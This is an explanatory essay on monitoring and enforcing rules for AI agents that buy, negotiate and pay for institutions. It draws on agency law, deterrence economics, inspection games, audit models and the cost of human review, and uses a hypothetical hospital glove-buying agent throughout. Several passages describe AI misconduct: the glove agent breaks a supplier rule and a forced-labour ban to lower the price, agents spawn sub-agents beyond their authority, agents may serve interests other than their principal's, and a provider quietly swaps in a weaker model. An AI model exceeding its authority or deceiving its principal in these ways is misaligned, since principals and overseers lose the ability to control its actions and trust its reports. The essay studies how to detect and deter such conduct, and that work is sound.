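# Monitoring and enforcing rules when AI agents act for people in institutions and markets

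## AI agents, the people they act for, and how rules are enforced

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions, such as making purchases or setting prices, towards a goal with little step-by-step direction. Companies use agents to find suppliers, negotiate contracts and pay bills, and consumers have begun to let them shop. Some agents check the work of people or of other software. All these agents operate under rules, from a firm's spending policy to competition law, and somebody has to check whether they follow those rules and respond when they don't. Lawyers have worked on this problem for centuries and economists for decades, with human agents in mind.

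Suppose a hospital needs disposable gloves and hires a purchasing company, which assigns the order to an AI agent. The hospital has a rule that it buys only from approved suppliers, and national law bans imports of goods made with forced labour. The lowest price from an approved supplier is $40,000. A supplier that the hospital has never vetted offers the same gloves for $34,000, and another unapproved supplier, whose factory uses forced labour, offers them for $31,000. An agent instructed to get the lowest price can save $6,000 by breaking the hospital's rule, or $9,000 by also breaking the law.

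The hospital is the principal, the person or organisation for whom the agent acts. The purchasing company is the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work (a hospital that ran its own agent would be both). Giving the agent authority to order and pay is delegation. A rule is any requirement or prohibition that applies to the agent's actions, whoever wrote it. Monitoring means observing or checking those actions to see whether the agent followed a rule, and an audit is a check of selected actions, usually afterwards. Enforcement is everything that makes a rule binding, including blocking an action beforehand and imposing sanctions afterwards, such as a warning, a fine, a suspension or the loss of any gain from the violation.

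"Agent" also has a narrower meaning in law. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a leading summary of American agency law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, incapable "at present" of being agents in the legal sense. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) reports this as the apparent consensus among lawyers and uses ideas from agency law only as a way of thinking about the software. The glove buyer is an agent only in the broader sense and owes the hospital no legal duties of its own, so any duties have to fall on the people and companies around it.

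### How a rule comes to bind

To enforce either rule on the glove order, people have to state the rule, observe the order, recognise a violation, trace it to whoever is responsible, and block, punish or repair it. If any of these steps fails, the rule goes unenforced.

A rule has to be stated precisely enough to apply to an action. Criado and Such (2015), in *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, write a rule as three elements: whether it obliges or forbids, the condition under which it applies, and the action it concerns. The hospital's rule forbids placing an order when the supplier is not on the list, and a computer can check that condition by comparing the supplier's name with the list. The law on forced labour has the same form, but its condition is a fact about a factory that does not appear on any invoice.

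Observation costs money, so traffic authorities put speed cameras at only a few critical places. Criado and Such illustrate the effects of partial observation with three robots that move between six offices under a rule against entering an occupied office. Cameras cover only some of the corridors. In the first round, all three robots move, and two of them break the rule where there are no cameras. The monitor registers only the move of the robot that complied, so it sanctions none of them. In the next round, a camera records one of the two violators leaving office *a*. The monitor already had a record of that robot starting in office *e*, so it can infer that the robot moved from *e* to *a* in the first round, when another robot was in *a*. In their simulations, this kind of reconstruction considerably increased the number of violations that the monitor detected.

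A hospital that never watches its agent place orders can still compare the boxes in the storeroom with the approved list. If it finds unlisted gloves after fifty orders, it knows that the agent broke the rule, but not which order included them. Criado and Such call this violation "discovered" and use "identified" only when the monitor knows the specific action. Until the hospital knows which order it was, nobody can cancel it or calculate the gain to take back.

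Enforcers can also choose whether to act before or after a violation. Researchers on multi-agent systems, in which several software agents interact, have long distinguished between making a violation impossible, which they call regimentation, and punishing it. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) describes a system by the paths it can take. Regimentation closes some of these paths, which reduces the agents' autonomy. Sanctions leave every path open but take resources from an agent that chooses a bad one. The dissertation *Governing Governance* (2017) gives the example of a railway, which can either build a barrier that admits only passengers with tickets, or let everyone board and remove anyone without a ticket who refuses to pay a fine.

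For an AI agent, the equivalent of the barrier is a guard, which is software outside the agent that permits or refuses an action before it takes effect. The hospital's payment system, for example, could refuse to pay an unlisted supplier. This is often better than punishment, but *Governing Governance* gives two reasons why it is not always suitable. First, some rules are hard to build into a barrier. The payment system cannot enforce the forced-labour ban because it cannot inspect the factory. Second, breaking a rule is sometimes justified, as when a driver exceeds the speed limit in an emergency. If the approved suppliers run out of gloves during an epidemic, a guard that refuses all other suppliers leaves the nurses without gloves.

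Punishment handles exceptions better because someone can look at the circumstances before deciding on a consequence. But it depends on somebody learning from it. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) treats sanctions as a way to encourage an agent's future compliance. A sanction comes after the offending order has gone out, and it won't stop the next one unless the agent changes its behavior.

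### What delegation costs, and who pays

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, gave economists the standard way to count the cost of all this. They define an agency relationship as a contract under which one party engages another to perform a service and hands over some authority to decide. Their own case was the manager who runs a company with other people's money. If both sides pursue their own interests, the agent will sometimes act against the principal's, and neither side can rule that out for free. Agency costs are the sum of three amounts:

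- what the principal spends on monitoring the agent;
- what the agent spends on giving assurance, for example by guaranteeing to compensate the principal (Jensen and Meckling call this bonding);
- the residual loss, which is the money value of the harm to the principal that remains despite both.

An AI agent has no money of its own to spend on assurance, so in the glove case the purchasing company would have to pay for the record-keeping and the insurance. Jensen and Meckling use "monitoring" more broadly than most people do, to include budget limits and operating rules. They would therefore count the cost of a spending cap as a monitoring cost, even though the cap acts as a block.

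In this framework, the aim is to keep total agency costs low. Suppose the hospital spends $5,000 a year on checking glove orders, the purchasing company spends $2,000 on assurance, and bad orders still cost the hospital $4,000. Agency costs are then $11,000. Doubling the checks might cut the loss to $1,000, but the total would rise to $13,000, so the hospital would do better to accept a few bad orders.

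That reasoning works for the hospital's own list but poorly for the law, because agency costs include only losses to the principal. Gloves from an unvetted supplier may tear, which hurts the hospital, so it has a reason to pay for checks. But gloves made with forced labour save the hospital $9,000 and harm workers in a factory abroad. Nobody who signed the contract gains by looking for the violation unless a public authority can find it and make it expensive. Kolt makes a related point that AI agents can serve their users too faithfully. An agent running an online shop may do just what its user wanted while discriminating unfairly on price or buying goods that do great environmental damage.

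The central question is who should check what, who should pay for the checks, and what consequences should follow. The answer may differ between two rules that apply to the same order.

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) gives reasons not to count on AI agents being designed so well that monitoring and enforcement become unnecessary. Most people dislike work, whereas a designer could in principle give an AI agent a reward function (the score that the agent learns to maximise) that rules out shirking. But a designer can't specify everything the agent should care about, just as a lawyer can't write a contract for every contingency. And because developers train these systems on data instead of writing out their behaviour, nobody can be sure what a given agent is optimising. The glove buyer, for example, causes trouble by working hard to get the price down, not by shirking.

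Hadfield and Koh add that shopping agents' mistakes don't affect prices if each consumer is too small to move prices and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. These conditions don't hold when agents share a bias towards one marketplace, and checking one consumer's purchases would be a poor way to detect that bias.

### Kolt's four problems and the usual remedies

Kolt's account starts from the same divergence between principal and agent and divides it into four problems.

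*Information asymmetry* means that the agent has information that the principal lacks. For example, a hospital that uses an AI agent to buy medical supplies has to guess beforehand whether a general-purpose assistant can handle the job. Afterwards, it sees a low price but cannot tell how the agent got it. The law requires human agents to disclose facts that matter to the principal. That duty is hard to apply to AI agents because researchers still cannot reliably establish what an agent "knows" or whether it reports this accurately.

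*Authority* concerns how much the principal allowed the agent to do. In Kolt's example, a principal tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months from an investment of $100,000, but doesn't specify which platform it may use, which customers it may target or what methods it may use. Under agency law, human agents are expected to infer what the principal reasonably wants and, in some circumstances, to ask. But each question takes up some of the time the principal meant to save by delegating.

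Problems of *loyalty* arise when an agent serves interests other than its principal's. Human agents must not take a private benefit from the principal's deals, help the other side, compete with the principal, or misuse confidential information. Kolt finds limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own. A more immediate concern is that profit-seeking companies build them. An agent could pass on a user's confidential data for marketing even if it had no interests of its own.

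In Kolt's list, *delegation* means an agent handing part of its task to others, which is better called sub-delegation. Agency law generally forbids this unless the agent reasonably believes that the principal consents, or an emergency makes it impossible to ask. AI agents can create further agents while doing a task. If the glove buyer sets up another agent to vet suppliers, it is unclear whether that agent should report to the glove buyer or to the hospital, and there is now one more agent between the hospital and the facts.

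Principals have traditionally used incentives before the work, monitoring during it and enforcement after it, and Kolt doubts that any of these would work unchanged for AI agents. Profit shares and bonuses work on people because people want money. Designing an AI agent to seek money would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to control, and it would not help with an agent that fails through incompetence. Monitoring is never complete even with human agents, and AI agents act faster and in greater numbers. A principal can enforce rules by ending the relationship, but Kolt questions whether fines or a damaged reputation would deter software that isn't designed to protect its money or reputation. These doubts are serious when the aim is to influence the agent itself, but they apply much less to the companies behind it, which seek profit, or to a guard that refuses a payment,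 which works the same way whatever the agent's goals are.

### Where agents already act

An AI agent can be subject to a rule, monitor whether others obey it, or enforce it by blocking or penalising violations. Company procurement already has examples of all three roles, sometimes within one product. Pactum (2026), which sells negotiating agents, released an agent in March that checks purchase requests for compliance with company policy, including preferred suppliers and approved prices, before other agents start to negotiate. It corrects some discrepancies itself and flags others to human buyers, so it monitors and, to a small extent, enforces. Vertice (2026) reports that its software had conducted more than 4,000 live negotiations covering $500 million by September. In one, the agent enforced a customer's data-protection policy by requiring a new software vendor to disclose the other firms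 that would process the data and to show a security certificate.

One supplier can also provide AI agents for both buying and checking. In April the finance-software company Ramp launched agents that find vendors, review contract terms and carry out compliance checks, according to PYMNTS's *Ramp Launches AI Agents to Automate Corporate Procurement* (2026). A month earlier, Ramp and the card network Visa had announced agents that pay corporate bills and curb spending for finance departments. It is unclear from the sales material whether a company should use the same supplier for both buying and checking.

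How widespread this is depends on what one counts. PYMNTS also reports a survey of American firms with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, in which 25% actively use generative AI in at least one step between the purchase request and the payment, and another 48% are considering it. AlixPartners' *The Future Of Procurement* (2026) describes a survey of procurement executives that used a stricter measure. Only about 5% of organisations had AI fully deployed across procurement, while 60% were planning or piloting it.

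Consumers are further behind in using agents. Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026) reported that the 2026 holiday season was the first with widely available assistants that can complete a purchase, such as Meta's Muse. Amazon has blocked some of them, which is regimentation by a seller. The commerce analyst Andrew Lipsman told Marketplace that most shoppers still use AI to find products and then click "buy" themselves. Search Engine Journal's *Cyber Monday AI Visits Converted 72% Better Than Other Traffic* (2026) reported Adobe figures showing that visits to American retail sites from AI services rose 91% on Cyber Monday and led to a purchase 72% more often than other visits. But Adobe counts people who follow a link from an AI service, and it gives no share of total sales. etailment's *KI-Shopping* (2026) cites a contrary measurement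 by the analytics firm Quantum Metric, which found that 3.01% of AI-referred visits ended in a purchase in the five days before Cyber Monday, compared with 3.82% of all retail visits. Orders over AI channels on the Shopify platform grew 6.6-fold in a year, but automated shopping agents still place far fewer orders than people do.

Companies seem to extend an agent's authority step by step. In *a16z对话*, a Chinese report of a podcast interview from October 2026, 鲍 relays an account from Vladimir Keil, head of the procurement start-up Lio. Keil says no customer trusts a fully autonomous negotiator on the first day, so at first a person approves the agent's proposal in every round, on deals of $10,000 or $20,000. As trust grows, customers let the agent negotiate alone over tens and then hundreds of thousands of dollars. Human experts stay involved in supply contracts worth hundreds of millions.

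Keil also argues that an imperfect negotiating agent carries almost no risk on purchases below $50,000, because large companies never used to negotiate them. This is plausible for price, but the argument does not address compliance with rules. Vertice reports that three in four software contracts among its customers' small, scattered purchases renew without review, so nobody is checking those suppliers' compliance either. The hospital's $31,000 glove order would also fall below the $50,000 threshold.

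## How often to check and how large a penalty to set

Few organisations will pay someone to check every small purchase an agent makes. They can check a sample instead, as long as whoever profits from a violation faces a large enough penalty when it is caught. Economists have a simple formula for how large the sample must be, but they have also identified many reasons it can mislead.

### The deterrence condition

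The formula goes back to Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, who revived a subject that economists had largely neglected since Jeremy Bentham wrote about it in 1789. Becker assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to do better from it than from other uses of their time and money. Suppose an offence brings in income Y, the chance of conviction is p, and the punishment is equivalent to losing a sum f. The expected utility of the offence is then

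p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y),

where U is the value that the offender puts on a given sum of money. Someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk cares only about the average result, so U(Y) is just Y and the expression shrinks to Y − p × f. Now write G for the gain and S for the sanction, and count compliance as zero. Breaking the rule doesn't pay if

p × S ≥ G.

Under the deterrence condition, the chance of a sanction (p) times its size (S) must at least equal the gain from the violation (G). S covers everything the violator loses, including any gain the enforcer takes back. Restitution alone, which returns the gain to those who lost it, makes S equal to G, so it deters only if the enforcer catches every violation (p = 1).

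For example, a health authority might fund 1,000 small clinics and require them to buy from approved suppliers. Each clinic's AI agent places one order, and each clinic would gain $2,000 if its agent bought elsewhere. Checking an order costs the authority $40. If the penalty is $4,000, the authority has to check half the orders for the average penalty to match the clinic's gain, so it spends $20,000 on 500 checks. If the penalty is $40,000, it only has to check one order in twenty, so it spends $2,000 on 50 checks. The larger penalty cuts spending on checks by 90%, while a clinic that breaks the rule still faces an average penalty of $2,000.

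If a clinic can pay only $10,000, the penalty is effectively $10,000, even if the rules set a higher one. The authority then needs 200 checks, which cost $8,000. All these figures assume that a check never misses a violation, but a person working through hundreds of orders will miss some. If a check catches only half of the violations it covers, the authority needs 400 checks and spends $16,000. In general, the number of checks is N × G ÷ (S × d), where N is the number of orders and d is the share of violations that a check catches. With d at one half, the authority would have to check all 1,000 orders if the penalty were $4,000, and even that would not be enough if the penalty were lower.

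The checks also have to be unpredictable. An agent that could tell which orders the authority was going to examine would comply on those and break the rule on the rest.

In this example, the clinic does the calculation and keeps the money. Experiments are needed to find out whether a language-model agent responds to penalties in the same way, since the formula can't show this.

### Why not make the penalty enormous?

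Becker noticed that the formula favours rare checks and harsh penalties, because police and courts use up resources while a fine only moves money from one party to another. If offenders are risk-neutral, so that only p × f matters to them, society does best by pushing p close to zero and raising f to compensate. Becker thought this might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished convicted criminals so severely while catching so few.

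Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, describe the sharper version that later economists worked out, in which the best fine is everything the offender owns. If the fine were lower, the authority could raise it and spend less on detection, keeping the expected fine (p × f) the same and saving money without changing anyone's behaviour. They add that many scholars find this result unrealistic, and much of the later literature is about what it leaves out.

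One omission is that offenders can run out of money. The $10,000 clinic is a mild case because it places only one order. Suppose it placed ten, broke the rule on all of them and spent the $20,000 it gained. The authority could collect only $10,000, even if it caught every violation. This matters for AI agents because a small firm can run many of them without having any more assets to pay penalties with.

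The best penalty also depends on people's attitude to risk. Someone who dislikes risk suffers more from a small chance of ruin than from a large chance of a modest fine, even if the average loss is the same. Such people are easier to deter, so the fine can be lower. A huge fine also imposes a real burden on the few who have to pay it. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that when people dislike risk, it is generally best to set the fine below the maximum and check more often. Becker, however, cites estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States in which the chance of conviction usually affected the number of offences more than the severity of the punishment did. In Becker's framework, that means the offenders liked risk. If clinics did too, 50 checks with a $40,000 penalty would deter them less than 500 checks with a $4,000 penalty. There is little reason to think that clinics resemble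 those offenders, but the two schemes deter clinics equally only if clinics are indifferent to risk.

Polinsky and Shavell point to work suggesting that very high penalties may also make juries less willing to convict and lead offenders to put more effort into avoiding detection. Another concern they list is marginal deterrence, the need to give offenders a reason to stop at the lesser offence. The glove buyer had two unapproved suppliers to choose from, and the one using forced labour was cheaper. If buying from either carries the maximum penalty and the same chance of discovery, the penalty gives a firm that has decided to break the hospital's rule no reason to avoid breaking the law too.

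Checks can also raise false alarms, which are flags against actions that broke no rule. Suppose the penalty is $10,000, and checks catch every violation but also wrongly flag 5% of the honest orders they cover. Complying then has less of an advantage, because clinics that comply can still be fined, and the authority needs 211 checks instead of 200. If every clinic complies, ten or eleven are each wrongly fined $10,000, or about $105,000 in all, while the authority spends less than $9,000 on checking. Raising the penalty to $40,000 reduces the number of checks to 53, but the wrongful fines still total about the same amount, now paid by two or three clinics instead of ten or eleven.

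The deterrence condition also assumes that the authority wants to prevent every violation. Polinsky and Shavell instead recommend a fine equal to the harm divided by the chance of detection, so that people break the rule only when they gain more than others lose. Such a fine would not deter the hospital that buys from an unlisted supplier in an epidemic. In their model the authority should even let the expected fine fall somewhat short of the harm, because it would save on checks and the extra violators would gain almost as much as others lose. But this reasoning counts the violator's gain as a benefit to society, which some writers reject and which is hard to accept when the gain comes from forced labour. Excluding such gains supports heavier penalties and more checks.

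When the budget is too small for the formula, it can be better to concentrate checks on some people than to spread them over everyone. Polinsky and Shavell credit this idea to Lando and Shavell, with the example of auditing taxpayers whose surnames begin with certain letters. Suppose the health authority can afford only 100 checks and the penalty is $10,000. If it spreads the checks over all 1,000 clinics, each clinic faces an expected penalty of $1,000 and gains by breaking the rule. If it announces that it will make all 100 checks among 500 named clinics, those clinics face an expected penalty of $2,000 and have no reason to break the rule. The other 500 will still break it, but the total number of violations falls by half.

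### When the inspector cannot promise to check

In Becker's model, the authority chooses a rate of checking and keeps to it. This is hard to do in practice, because if the penalty works, the checks find nothing, and someone will eventually propose saving the $8,000 they cost.

Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, argues against the whole Becker approach on this point. A person deciding whether to go out without an umbrella can treat the chance of rain as given, because the weather doesn't respond to people's plans. But the police do respond to drivers, so a driver deciding whether to speed can't treat them the same way. If drivers speed, the police have a reason to patrol. When the police patrol, drivers slow down, the police relax, and drivers speed again. Tsebelis calls the mistake of treating an opponent like the weather the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", after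 the castaway who behaved as if he were alone until he found a footprint.

Economists call this situation an inspection game. No fixed pair of choices is stable, because one side would always gain by switching. In the only equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, both sides choose between their actions at random, with particular probabilities. To find those probabilities, let k be the cost of a check and v the value to the inspector of catching a violation.

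The inspector will check some orders and skip others only if a check is worth exactly what it costs. This requires the violation rate times v to equal k, so the violation rate is k ÷ v. Similarly, a clinic will break the rule sometimes and follow it at other times only if the rate of checking times S equals G, so the rate of checking is G ÷ S.

In this model, the violation rate does not depend on the size of the penalty. Suppose that catching a violation is worth $400 to the health authority, perhaps because it can cancel the order before bad gloves reach a ward. If each check costs $40, 10% of orders break the rule. If the penalty is $10,000, the authority checks 20% of orders. Out of 1,000 orders, there are 100 violations and 200 checks. The checks catch 20 violations, which is worth $8,000 to the authority, the same amount the checks cost. Raising the penalty to $40,000 reduces the number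 of checks to 50, but the number of violations stays at 100. Cutting the cost of a check to $4 reduces the violations to 10 without changing the number of checks.

If the authority could commit to slightly more than 200 checks, it would deter every clinic. Without that commitment, it makes about the same number of checks and 100 violations still occur.

Tsebelis shows that rewarding compliance in this model also leaves the violation rate unchanged and only reduces enforcement. As with larger penalties, violations fall at first, but the police respond by enforcing less, and the violation rate returns to its earlier level.

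The result requires four assumptions about preferences. The clinic prefers to break the rule when nobody is checking and to comply when somebody is. The authority prefers to check when there is a violation and to save its money when there isn't. If a check costs more than a catch is worth, the authority never checks and everyone breaks the rule. In practice, the most important assumption is that v, the value of a catch, does not depend on the penalty. If the authority keeps the fines, a $10,000 fine raises v from $400 to $10,400 and the violation rate falls to about 0.4%. Larger penalties then reduce violations, but the authority also makes money from false alarms.

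In equilibrium, each side does equally well whatever it chooses, so critics often object that it is unclear why either would mix its choices in the exact proportions that keep the other indifferent. Tsebelis answers that nobody has to randomise deliberately. The same proportions can emerge from many police officers and drivers with slightly different incentives, or from people who switch to whatever worked better last time.

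But that second route may not lead to a steady rate. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) models inspectors and citizens who imitate one another. In very large populations, inspection and crime oscillate. In simulations with limited numbers of people, chance can push a whole population into one kind of behaviour, and crime is no longer independent of penalties, as it was in Tsebelis's result. The citizens are simulated, but the results suggest that the equilibrium is a poor guide to what a small group of inspectors and firms will do in any particular year.

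The more practical reply is that an inspector can sometimes bind itself to a rate of checking. The health authority could program its payment system to hold a random fifth of orders for checking, or write the rate into its contracts with the clinics. Larger fines would then deter violations, as Becker argued, for as long as nobody switches the system off. Tsebelis's argument still applies to an authority that decides each month whether checking is worthwhile, and that authority would do better to invest in making checks cheaper than to threaten larger fines.

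### Paying AI providers by results

In the examples so far, violators were punished, but many contracts allow no penalty beyond withholding payment. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) study a customer who pays an AI provider for a strong model but cannot see which model does the work. The provider can save money by quietly using a weaker one. The paper cites earlier research that found this kind of substitution hard to detect from the answers alone.

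The proposed contract has two stages of checking. The customer first gets a cheap, unreliable signal, such as the length of an answer or the results of a few software tests. Depending on that signal, the customer either pays straight away or buys a costly inspection, such as a human review or a longer series of tests, and pays according to what it reveals. The contract fixes beforehand which signals lead to an inspection and what the provider earns in each case. Payments can't be negative, so the harshest penalty is to pay the provider nothing. The provider then picks the model that earns it the most profit.

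Inspection can cost as much as the deal would gain, as the paper's smallest example shows. A weak model costs the provider nothing to run and is worth nothing to the customer, while a strong model costs $1 to run and is worth $2. The cheap signal is the same for both, so the customer can't use it to tell them apart. An inspection costs $1 and always identifies the model. If the two sides trusted each other, the strong model would create $1 of value. Without trust, the customer has to pay $1 for the inspection and $1 to cover the provider's cost, which uses up the full $2. The customer does no worse by accepting the weak model and paying nothing.

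Random inspection appears to solve this. The customer could inspect only one answer in ten, pay $10 if the inspection finds the strong model, and pay nothing otherwise. The provider still earns an average of $1 per answer from using the strong model, but inspection now costs the customer an average of 10 cents per answer, so the customer keeps 90 cents. With one inspection in a hundred and a payment of $100, the customer keeps 99 cents. There is no best contract, because the customer can always inspect more rarely and promise more. Saig and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the customer would otherwise have to pay for inspections, and that the cost of checking can be made arbitrarily close to zero.

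This is Becker's enormous fine turned into an enormous prize, and it is just as unrealistic. No customer has an unlimited budget, and a provider with the slightest dislike of risk would refuse a contract that almost never pays. Saig and colleagues therefore consider two restrictions, either of which is enough to ensure that a best contract exists:

- The customer cannot commit to a rate of inspection. The provider will believe in random checks only if the customer is truly indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting, as in the inspection game.
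- An inspection can never increase the payment. This suits cases such as software, where a closer look tends to uncover faults.

Either restriction eliminates the savings in the small example. If the customer inspects half of the answers, the provider needs $2 for each good inspection to make the strong model worthwhile. When an inspection can't raise the payment, the customer must also pay at least $2 without an inspection. The average cost, including inspections, is then $2.50, compared with $2 for inspecting every answer. When the customer can't commit, not inspecting has to cost as much as inspecting, which is $2 plus $1 for the inspection, so the average cost is $3. Random inspection can still help modestly in other cases. In an example with three models, Saig and colleagues find that it lowers the customer's total cost from 6.6 to 6.375 when inspections can't raise payments, and to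 6.315 when the customer can't commit.

Saig and colleagues also tried the two-stage contract on data from real models. The first experiment used 805 questions from a public benchmark and three older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. The cheap signal was whether an answer was longer than 250 characters. The inspection compared the answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo and cost 30 cents, the going rate for a human judge. They assumed that an answer that won the comparison was worth $2 to the customer.

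Under the best contract, the customer paid 3 cents for any long answer without inspecting it, but inspected short answers and paid 47 cents for each one that won. This was enough to make the provider use GPT-4o, and it left the customer with $1.00 per question, 14% more than the best contract without the optional second stage. Only 11% of GPT-4o's answers were short, so inspections cost an average of about 3 cents per question. The two-stage contract was still better when inspections cost five times as much or one-fifth as much. When the researchers resampled the questions, it was strictly better in about 90% of cases, usually by between 1.5% and 21%. However, the $2 value is a guess, and the advantage disappears if answers are worth so little that no inspection is worth its cost, or so much that the customer should inspect everything.

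The second experiment covered software repair, using six OpenAI models and their success rates on a benchmark of 500 reported bugs. GPT-5 mini is a tempting substitute for GPT-5 because it fixed 59.8% of the bugs, compared with 65% for GPT-5, which cost about eight times as much to run. A few tests will rarely show which of the two was used. In the basic version, the customer ran two tests and could then pay for eight more. When tests were cheap, the best contract had the customer run the extra tests only if both initial tests succeeded. As tests became more expensive, it was better to run them only if both had failed, and eventually not to run them at all. At one assumed price per test, the best design was three initial tests and 17 further ones.

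The researchers simulated these test results from each model's average success rate and treated the tests as independent. Independence makes the problem much easier, because a best contract then needs to pay for only one combination of first signal and inspection result. In the general case, no efficient method can come close to the best contract unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The customer also has to know what each model costs to run and how often it succeeds, which providers may not want to disclose.

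### Auditing claims, proposals and teams

Many rules depend on what people report about themselves, such as their income or stock of medical supplies. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, work out how an agency should audit such claims when applicants lie whenever they would gain from it. Their leading example is an American benefit programme for people with less than $2,000 in countable assets. In the model, the agency announces the probability of auditing each type of claim, and applicants then settle on the stable set of responses that is worst for the agency.

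Suppose low claims bring $1,000, high claims bring $2,000, and the penalty for a false high claim is $4,000. Lying gains a person $1,000, so the deterrence condition requires the agency to audit a quarter of high claims. Everyone entitled to the low payment lies if the agency audits less than that, and everyone is honest if it audits more. At exactly a quarter, they are indifferent and may all lie, so the agency's guaranteed payoff is 0.25 in the paper's units, compared with nearly 1.875 just above that rate. The agency therefore does better to audit slightly more than the condition requires.

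Das and colleagues also prove that a larger penalty or a cheaper audit never makes the agency worse off. This doesn't contradict Tsebelis, because their agency can commit to its audit rates. When the penalty rises, it audits less and still gets the same behaviour from those it audits.

A fixed budget creates a different danger because widespread lying can sustain itself. With 1,000 applicants and the payments above, this can happen whatever the agency does if it has 250 audits or fewer. Suppose half the applicants are entitled to the high payment. If everyone is honest, 250 audits cover half of the high claims, far more than needed to deter lying. If everyone who isn't entitled to the high payment claims it too, the same audits cover only a quarter of the high claims, and liars lose nothing on average. The model assumes that an audit always exposes a lie, that the penalty is at least as large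 as the payment, and that no single applicant is large enough to affect the totals. A company filing thousands of claims through AI agents would violate the last assumption.

Inspection can also help a principal choose well, without punishing anyone. In *Delegation with Costly Inspection*, Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues (2025) consider a principal who must pick one of several options and can ask an expert who knows the value of each. The expert has different preferences and may lie, but the principal can pay to inspect any option before deciding. If exactly one of 100 suppliers is any good and each inspection costs $100, searching alone takes about 50 inspections on average, or $5,000. If an expert names a supplier, a single inspection shows whether it is the good one. But if inspections are expensive enough, the principal does better to pick the option with the best average record and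 inspect nothing.

Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove that searching alone and always inspecting the expert's proposal can each achieve only a negligible fraction of what the best procedure would. When consulting the expert is free, the principal can secure at least a third of the best possible result by either inspecting a single proposal from the expert and accepting it if it is good enough, or ignoring the expert and searching or choosing alone, whichever is expected to do better in the case at hand. The guarantee rises to a half if all inspections cost the same. It holds whatever the expert's preferences are, which is useful when an AI agent's aims are uncertain. However, the principal must know how the value of each option is distributed before asking, and a hospital considering suppliers it has never used may not know this.

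Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, studies a principal who can measure only a team's combined output, and less accurately as the team grows. Each agent earns a fixed amount plus a bonus that depends on the measured output. Ray finds that when measurement gets worse, the principal should mainly use fewer agents, whereas the standard advice is to make pay depend less on the measurement. For instance, if the variance of the measurement error (a standard measure of noise) grows with the square of the team's size, doubling the noise shrinks the best team by about 29% and leaves the bonus rate unchanged. Adding an AI supervisor that can spend resources on better measurement allows larger teams. The supervisor is worth hiring when noise is moderate, because a fixed monitoring system is good enough when there is little noise, and motivating the supervisor costs too much when there is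 a lot.

The model treats the agents as identical, responsive to pay and averse to risk. Ray defends the assumption of risk aversion by suggesting that a run of bad results could exhaust an agent's computing budget and shut it down. That may describe some future agents, but today it better describes the companies that supply them. The assumption is important because noise matters in this model only through the extra pay that agents demand for bearing risk. If they demand none, the formula sets no limit on team size, however badly the principal measures the team's work.

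## What human review costs and how much it lets people delegate

The $40 spent on each check of a clinic's order pays for a person's time. A health authority that wants more AI agents can rent more computing power the same day, but training more people who can judge the agents' work takes years. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build an economic model on this difference in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at most kinds of work.) They conclude that competent reviewers' time will replace machines' ability as the limit on how much work organisations can safely hand over.

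### The cost of doing a task and the cost of checking it

The model compares two costs for every task. One is the cost of having an agent do it:

cost to automate = difficulty of the task ÷ computing power.

Computing power here also stands for the recorded knowledge that agents can draw on. As it grows, the cost of automating any task falls towards zero. The other is the cost of having a person verify the result:

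cost to verify = reviewer's wage × feedback time ÷ reviewer's experience.

Feedback time is how long it takes to learn the truth about a result, which ranges from milliseconds for some programming errors to years for an investment in a start-up. Experience shortens the wait because an expert can often tell early that something is wrong. If a reviewer paid $60 an hour needs half an hour to establish whether an agent has understood a supply contract, the check costs $30. A reviewer with twice the experience could do it in 15 minutes, which would cost $15 at the same wage but $45 at $180 an hour. Catalini and colleagues expect experience to raise the cost of checking in the most demanding fields, where experts' pay may rise faster than their speed.

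An organisation automates a task if an agent is cheaper than a person. It can afford to verify the result if verifying costs less than its verification budget, which is the most it will pay for safety on that task. The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify.

For example, suppose a hospital's work consists of 100 tasks. Agents can do 70 of them cheaply, and people can afford to verify 50, but only 30 tasks are in both groups. The hospital can safely delegate those 30. Another 40 are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, which Catalini and colleagues call the "runaway risk zone". People can afford to verify 20 that agents can't yet do cheaply, and the last 10 are too expensive either to automate or to verify. The measurability gap is 70 − 50, or 20 tasks, which is half the number in the risk zone. Catalini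 and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the risk zone drives the danger. The gap equals the size of the risk zone once agents can do all 100 tasks cheaply.

The model predicts that organisations will delegate the tasks in the risk zone anyway, because they keep the savings while other people bear part of the harm. That harm depends on three things:

harmful output = share of agents' work that departs from what people wanted × share that nobody verifies × total amount of agents' work.

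If agents do 10,000 jobs, 10% of them go against what people wanted, and 40% of those go unverified, nobody catches 400 bad jobs. With ten times as many jobs, that number rises to 4,000 unless a larger share is verified.

Catalini and colleagues expect verification to shrink instead. In their model, people gain experience through routine work or deliberate practice and lose it at a steady rate. If agents take over half the routine work and nobody arranges other practice, experience eventually halves and the cost of verification doubles. They cite a study that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. This fits the mechanism, but it doesn't show that anyone has become worse at checking. Experts' corrections also become training data, which helps agents take over the experts' tasks.

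The model includes three ways to counter this. Making deployers pay for failures raises their verification budgets, training raises experience, and better records shorten feedback time. Expert review should therefore continue in fields such as health care and finance, where failure is expensive, while other fields review only samples.

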